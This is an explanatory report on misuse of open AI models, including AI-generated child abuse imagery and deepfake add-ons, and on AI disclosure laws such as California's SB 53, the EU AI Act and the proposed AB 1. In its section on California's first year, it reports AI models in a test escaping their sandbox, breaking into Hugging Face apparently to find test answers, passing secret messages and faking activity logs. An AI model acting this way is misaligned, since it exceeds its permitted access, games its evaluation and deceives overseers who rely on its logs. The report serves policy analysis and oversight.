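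In the first half of 2025, the IWF confirmed AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on 210 web pages, compared with 42 in the same months of 2024. These counts depend on where analysts look and what people report, and they don't identify the model behind each image. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, state that most such material currently comes from open-source models.

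Open models attract offenders partly because they are easy to adapt. With a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a user trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The 2025 study *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable add-ons and altered models that imitate identifiable people, mostly on the website Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

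About 96% of these models depicted women, ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a model could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The researchers counted models and downloads, so they could not tell how many abusive images people had made, but many of the models' descriptions indicated a sexual purpose.

This meets most of Kapoor and colleagues' test. People could already make fake sexual images with photo editing, but each one took skill and time. An add-on lets someone with little skill make any number of them, and the victim has no effective defence. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can at least tighten its filters, as X eventually did with Grok.

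Developers can't filter a model's output after people have downloaded it, so some try to prevent the model from learning to generate child abuse images. They may remove abuse images and adult pornography from the training data. However, a model can combine things it has only seen separately, so it may still gain the ability from pictures of children and pictures of naked adults. American law forbids researchers to test this by generating abuse images, even to make a model safer.

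Kale and colleagues therefore used a harmless substitute. They trained image models on about 4,000 pictures of people with a particular hair colour and no glasses, plus pictures of people with other hair colours wearing glasses. They then checked whether a model could generate people with that particular hair colour wearing glasses, a combination missing from its training data. Blonde people in glasses appeared in about 0.1% of generated images when the training data included 750 pictures of people in glasses, and in 1.5% when it included 1,000.

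Those figures describe what the models did with little guidance. In a second experiment, with black hair, the researchers steered the model towards one feature and then the other. It produced the combination 27% of the time after training on 250 pictures of glasses, and 9% of the time after training on 64. Small models and faces are very different from the real problem, but the result suggests that a developer would have to remove nearly all the relevant pictures to stop a determined user.

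### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Many developers release models under licences that forbid certain uses. The image generator Stable Diffusion, whose model card warns against misuse, was released under one called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. The licence prohibits exploiting or harming children, spreading false information to hurt others, and using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Anyone who distributes the model, or a version adapted from it, must impose the same restrictions.

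Such licences have become common. In a 2024 paper, Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories that had used these licences by the end of 2023. Meta's Llama 2 language model also came with a list of prohibited uses.

A licence can help prevent misapplication for the same reason a model card can. If a clinic's lawyer reads that the licence forbids using a model to interpret medical results, the clinic has a legal reason to stop as well as a practical one. Breaching a contract is unlikely to deter people who make child abuse images, since they are already committing a serious crime. The developer would also have to identify them to enforce the licence.

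The restrictions often disappear as models pass from one developer to another. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), James Jewitt and colleagues examined the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project's licence dropped restrictions that the model's licence had imposed. A programmer who found only the final project might not learn that the restrictions existed. The study did not track how people used the models, so it cannot show how many broke a restriction.

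Enforcement can be difficult even when the user is known, as Meta found with Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a Llama model to build a military intelligence tool, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the model off.

The websites that host models have more practical power. Hawkins and colleagues noted that the deepfake models they found broke the hosts' rules, so the rules alone had achieved little. In May 2025, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from its payment processors. Such a ban makes the models harder to find but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

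### Model cards that reveal missing safeguards

A model card that lists child-safety measures could help a school or a software company choose a well-protected image generator. Kale and colleagues add that filling in that part of the card gives developers a natural point at which to check their safeguards. But the same information can show offenders which models lack protection.

Few cards contain this information. Kale and colleagues looked for public cards for 14 popular image and video generators and found them for nine. The five without cards included Midjourney and Grok Imagine. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported tests concerning children and child abuse material. DALL-E 3's card covered explicit content in general, and the other six covered none of these topics. The researchers caution that a developer may have safeguards it has not documented.

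Offenders probably gain less from the cards than careful users do. An offender can download an open model and test it, or ask others on the forums that the IWF monitors. A school can't legally or ethically run the same test, so it depends much more on what the developer discloses. The balance would change if a card explained exactly how a filter worked, because that could save an attacker time even on a well-protected model. As with jailbreaks, a developer can avoid most of this danger by publishing results without methods.

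Disclosure also doesn't oblige anyone to add a safeguard. As Kale and colleagues point out, a developer can currently release a model with no safeguard against generating child abuse images, and a truthful model card would only record that fact. They want governments to require developers to disclose whether they filtered such material from their training data, and to make people liable for intentionally building models to produce it.

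### Openness about a model and release of the model

People often call a model "open" because anyone can download it, but being able to download a model may reveal very little about how the developer built or tested it. Chakraborti and colleagues found test results for only 15.9% of the usable models on Hugging Face, and documentation of risks for far fewer. Conversely, Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model.

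| Model | What the developer disclosed | What anyone could download |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2, until November 2019 | A technical paper and samples | Smaller versions only |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A detailed system card | Nothing |
| Grok Imagine, early 2026 | No model card | Nothing |
| A typical model on Hugging Face | Little or nothing about risks | The trained model |
| OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | Training data, code and test results | The trained model |

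Publishing documentation about a model affects misuse differently from releasing the model itself. A clinic that needs to know what a model does badly can learn this from the documentation without downloading the model. Someone who wants to make abusive images needs the model but not the documentation. Releasing a model does help outsiders check a developer's claims, but vetted testers can do much of that checking with private access.

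Disclosing training data can also expose a danger that testing the model would miss. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of images. Because the list was public, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could search it in 2023. He found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Nobody outside the company that developed a model could do this if its training data were secret.

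LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, took it offline and in August 2024 published a cleaned version. That month the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which developers had trained on the old data, from its page on Hugging Face. By then people had been downloading the model for almost two years, and other users still offered copies.

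## Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Most of the disclosures described so far are voluntary, so companies can stop making them. Disclosure laws limit that choice. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law of its kind. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. The American laws deal mainly with rare disasters, such as a biological attack planned with AI, so they cover much less misuse than their supporters' talk of transparency might suggest.

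### Which companies and dangers SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, sorts developers by computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting companies under the same control. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained an image generator with far less computing power has no duties under SB 53, even if people misuse its product.

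The duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision;
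- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Much malicious use falls outside this definition. Grok's sexualized images humiliated many people but fit none of the three categories. The 2025 espionage campaign that relied on Claude probably doesn't fit either, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Almost all misapplication falls outside the definition too, because it usually harms few people at once. A doctor who relies on an unsuitable tool, for example, usually harms one patient at a time.

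The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. But the other source can't be another foundation model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous output by pointing out that a competitor's model would have given the same answer.

### What companies must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, so the state attorney general can now enforce a policy that used to be voluntary. However, the company writes the framework itself and can make it easier to follow by keeping it vague.

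Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The statement of intended uses may prevent some misapplication, but SB 53 does not require developers to list what a model does badly.

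Companies can redact trade secrets and details whose release would threaten security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

AB 2013, another California law that took effect the same day, requires developers to disclose details of their training data. According to LAist, Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index, hopes the law will make up for some of what SB 53 leaves out.

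### Which incidents the state hears about

In California, frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

| What a developer must report | What this leaves out |
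|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters, and a person dies or is hurt | A theft that has not yet hurt anyone |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | An attempted attack that fails |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt | A loss of control that damages only data |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Deception in a test designed to bring it out |

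The first two gaps matter most for malicious use. A thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, yet the company doesn't have to tell the state until somebody is injured. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, referred to several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create biological weapons. If such an attempt fails, the developer doesn't have to report it. NASA's aviation reporting system, by contrast, is useful largely because pilots report mistakes that didn't hurt anyone.

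The public doesn't see these reports. Cal OES can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and from January 2027 it must produce an anonymised annual summary. Large developers also send Cal OES a confidential summary of the risks from models they use in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

### Whistleblowers, penalties and the weakening of the bill

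An employee may be the only person who can tell that a company's safety report is false. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

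The dispute is over which workers SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The final law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version would have protected contractors too, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. An engineer in another department who finds evidence of danger may therefore have no protection.

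Employees outside the safety team keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. But that law protects people who report legal violations, so an employee outside the team who reports a serious danger that breaks no rule could still face retaliation.

SB 53's penalties are low. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers. Only the attorney general can recover the penalty, so the law gives the victims of a disaster no new right to sue. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

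The case for SB 53, the weaker bill, is that it became law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had earlier written SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor to make SB 53 a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

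New York and Illinois used California's SB 53 as a blueprint, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The EU's AI Act is binding, and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Public disclosure | Reported to government, mostly in confidence | Outside checks |
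|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Critical incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Companies describe any they use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Incidents within 72 hours; reports on internal use | A new state oversight office, but no compulsory audits |
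| Illinois | Enacted in July 2026 | Safety framework | Incidents | Compulsory third-party audits of large developers |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; European Commission able to enforce them since August 2026 | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to limit risk | Full safety framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

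Illinois was the first state to require such audits, as MLex (2026) reported, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law.

Unlike SB 53, the EU code requires companies that sign it to report the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody has been hurt. They must report this, like any other serious security breach, within five days, so governments have a chance to warn others before the thief uses the model. The deadline is two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm.

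The AI Act also does more about misapplication than the American laws. It requires developers to give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can do and where they fail. A supplier of hospital software can use that information to decide against building an unsuitable tool, without relying on doctors to read a 200-page system card.

European fines can also be much larger. A developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with revenue of $10 billion could owe up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

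### The first year in California

The largest American developers already published safety frameworks and system cards, so SB 53 mostly made existing practices compulsory. But a developer that departs from its own framework may now be violating the law, whereas before it would only have broken a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that OpenAI's framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

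The hardest case for the reporting rule came that summer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI switched off its safety filters in an internal test to measure how well its models could hack. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service connected to the outside world, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Nobody was misusing the models, but if the state doesn't hear about a case like this, it may not hear about serious misuse either.

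According to Cal OES, OpenAI did not have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the agency, told lawmakers on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED says this is because SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only deception in a test designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

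Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like the fourth kind of incident on California's list, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It would count only if it also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which people could reasonably dispute. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still considers it unclear whether the hack was reportable. If officials, journalists and lawmakers read the rule differently, companies probably do too.

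Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the first annual summary is not due until 2027. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack, but no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it.

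California did not require OpenAI to make the hack public, but the disclosure led Anthropic to check its own models. In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru says the company reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. A confidential report to Cal OES would probably not have prompted that search, because the law provides for the agency to share reports with other parts of government but not with rival developers.

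### "Trust but verify"

In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviewed California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues. The paper starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act before they understand the risks, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies know the technology best, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the results, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues consider this a critical first step, but want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents.

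So far California has mostly trusted what AI developers report rather than verifying it. Cal OES receives summaries, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a model or demand the test results behind a summary. OpenAI set the terms even for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack. It let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, though it had noticed something irregular in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

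California has begun to set standards for AI auditors. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on how outside organisations can verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence, according to CIO Dive. Unlike the Illinois law, these laws do not require developers to hire an auditor.

### The proposal to put evaluators inside companies

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would go much further. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the bill, and Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) goes through its text.

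| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | One |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
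| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Independent oversight | None required | Evaluators inside each large developer, whom the state assigns |
| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES could demand information or suspend a model |

Because the state would assign the evaluators, a company could not choose a lenient one. Evaluators who work inside the company could also notice a problem months before it releases a model. However, American regulators have long stationed examiners inside large banks, and critics complain that some examiners come to share the bank's point of view. California would have to guard against the same problem, perhaps by moving evaluators between companies.

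Reports filed under the shorter deadlines will also contain more mistakes, because a company may need more than 24 hours to find out what happened. That is probably acceptable if the company can correct its report later, as SB 53 already allows, because the authorities can do little with an accurate report that arrives after the damage is done.

AB 1 would require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. It would do less about everyday malicious use, since lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to one still doesn't help someone who has lost savings to a voice-cloning scam or a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered.

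AB 1 has strong backing. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists Bonta among the bill's sponsors, and Mowshowitz notes support from individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November, Newsom's administration had recommended compulsory outside testing, wider incident reporting and a power to shut models down. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly. But legislators had not yet begun to amend AB 1, the stage at which SB 53 lost some of its strongest provisions.

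### Models that a company uses only in-house

SB 53 requires its fullest public report when a company releases a model. By then, staff may have used the model for months, during which an insider could misuse it or a spy could steal it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

Tying disclosure to release can also give companies bad incentives. If a launch has to wait for a document, managers will press the safety team to finish it quickly, and its quality may suffer. A company that finds the public report awkward can postpone the release and keep using the model privately, where outsiders learn less about it. Reports on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, would largely remove both incentives, but a company could then use a dangerous new model for almost three months before the next report was due.

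SB 53 partly meets the objection by requiring companies to submit confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and companies following the EU code are expected to report how they use a model internally. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that neither specifies what companies should disclose about that use. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 by submitting a few reassuring paragraphs.

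The paper suggests more specific questions. How long do models work without a person directing them? What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review? Has anyone tested whether a model can fool the programs that monitor it? For malicious use, the most relevant questions are probably how many employees can use a model, what they are forbidden to do with it, and how the company would notice if they did it.

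Detailed answers could help a spy or a competitor. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. The paper's remedy is to publish summaries, sometimes after a delay, and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This is sensible for safeguards, but Cal OES has little power to check what it receives. SB 27, a companion bill to AB 1, would require companies to report publicly each month how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers, and would have an independent party verify the reports.

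### Cost and federal objections

Companies that operate in all four jurisdictions will soon have to follow several sets of rules with different deadlines and definitions. California's SB 53 limits compliance costs by exempting smaller companies from most duties and accepting documents that developers already write. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because detailed technical rules can't keep pace with AI. Placing evaluators inside every large developer would cost considerably more, though a company that spends $100 million a year on research can probably afford it.

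Other critics think states should not regulate frontier AI at all. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local that he had no regrets about opposing SB 1047, because regulation works better at the federal level.

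Blocking state laws now would mostly leave companies to decide what to disclose, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law and the White House has kept the details of its voluntary testing scheme secret. One national rule would be simpler, and SB 53 already allows Cal OES to let companies follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of California's, provided the federal standard is about as strict or stricter.

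### Evidence from restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Nobody can yet measure whether these laws reduce harm, but researchers have studied compulsory disclosure for much longer in other fields. In one of the best-known cases, Los Angeles County began converting restaurants' hygiene inspection scores into letter grades in January 1998, after a television exposé of dirty kitchens. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B, and the 70s a C. Restaurants displayed the grade where customers could see it before entering.

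Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the results in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose, and customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. Most importantly, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. It seemed that customers read the grades, restaurants cleaned their kitchens in response, and fewer people became seriously ill as a result.

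In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader published *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, which disputed the last step. They used more hospital data, along with separate records of illnesses that California requires doctors and laboratories to report. With these improvements, the fall in illness no longer appeared. They also found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began. Illness there would have fallen as the outbreak ended, even without grades.

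An outbreak like this can mislead a comparison that looks sound. Jin and Leslie had compared the change in Los Angeles with the change elsewhere, much as Liang and colleagues did for model cards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every region normally has 100 admissions a month. An outbreak raises the Los Angeles figure to 125 in the year before grading, and it then returns to normal:

estimated effect = (100 − 125) − (100 − 100) = −25

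That is a fall of 20% from the earlier level, even though the grades in this example did nothing.

As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues looked for the same fall in other Southern California counties, none of which had changed how it graded restaurants, and found it there too. This is strong evidence that the grades did not cause the whole 20% fall. Grading may still have prevented some illness, because ordinary variation could hide a small benefit.

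The findings about scores and customers do not depend on the hospital data. However, a higher score doesn't always mean a cleaner kitchen. In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. Inspectors may become reluctant to give a bad grade when it can ruin a business.

### What the restaurant studies imply for AI laws

Restaurant grades met nearly every condition for disclosure to work. A government inspector set the grade, and customers, who were the people at risk of illness, could read it in a second and eat elsewhere. Under SB 53, the company writes its own report, which may run to hundreds of pages, and the victims of an attack are usually not its customers. If even letter grades did not clearly reduce illness, lawmakers should not assume that published safety reports will reduce misuse by informing the public.

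The restaurant studies are less relevant to confidential reporting, which works through officials rather than customers. An agency that learns of a stolen model can warn others even if no one reads a system card. But the agency must hear in time and have the power to act, and the first year of SB 53 gives reason to doubt both.

AI laws will also be harder to evaluate than restaurant grades. Researchers can't simply compare California with a state that has no such law, because companies release the same models in both and Californian disclosures are available everywhere. Too few developers fall just above or just below the $500 million revenue threshold for a reliable comparison between the two groups. Catastrophes are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence that a law had worked.

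Better measures would use more frequent events, tracking how quickly companies report security breaches, how many failed attacks they detect and how soon they repair reported flaws. California will need figures from both before and after a change in the law. If AB 1 passes, the number of reported incidents will almost certainly jump, because more kinds of incident will count. Cal OES could keep the figures comparable by also publishing how many of the new reports would have met the old definition.
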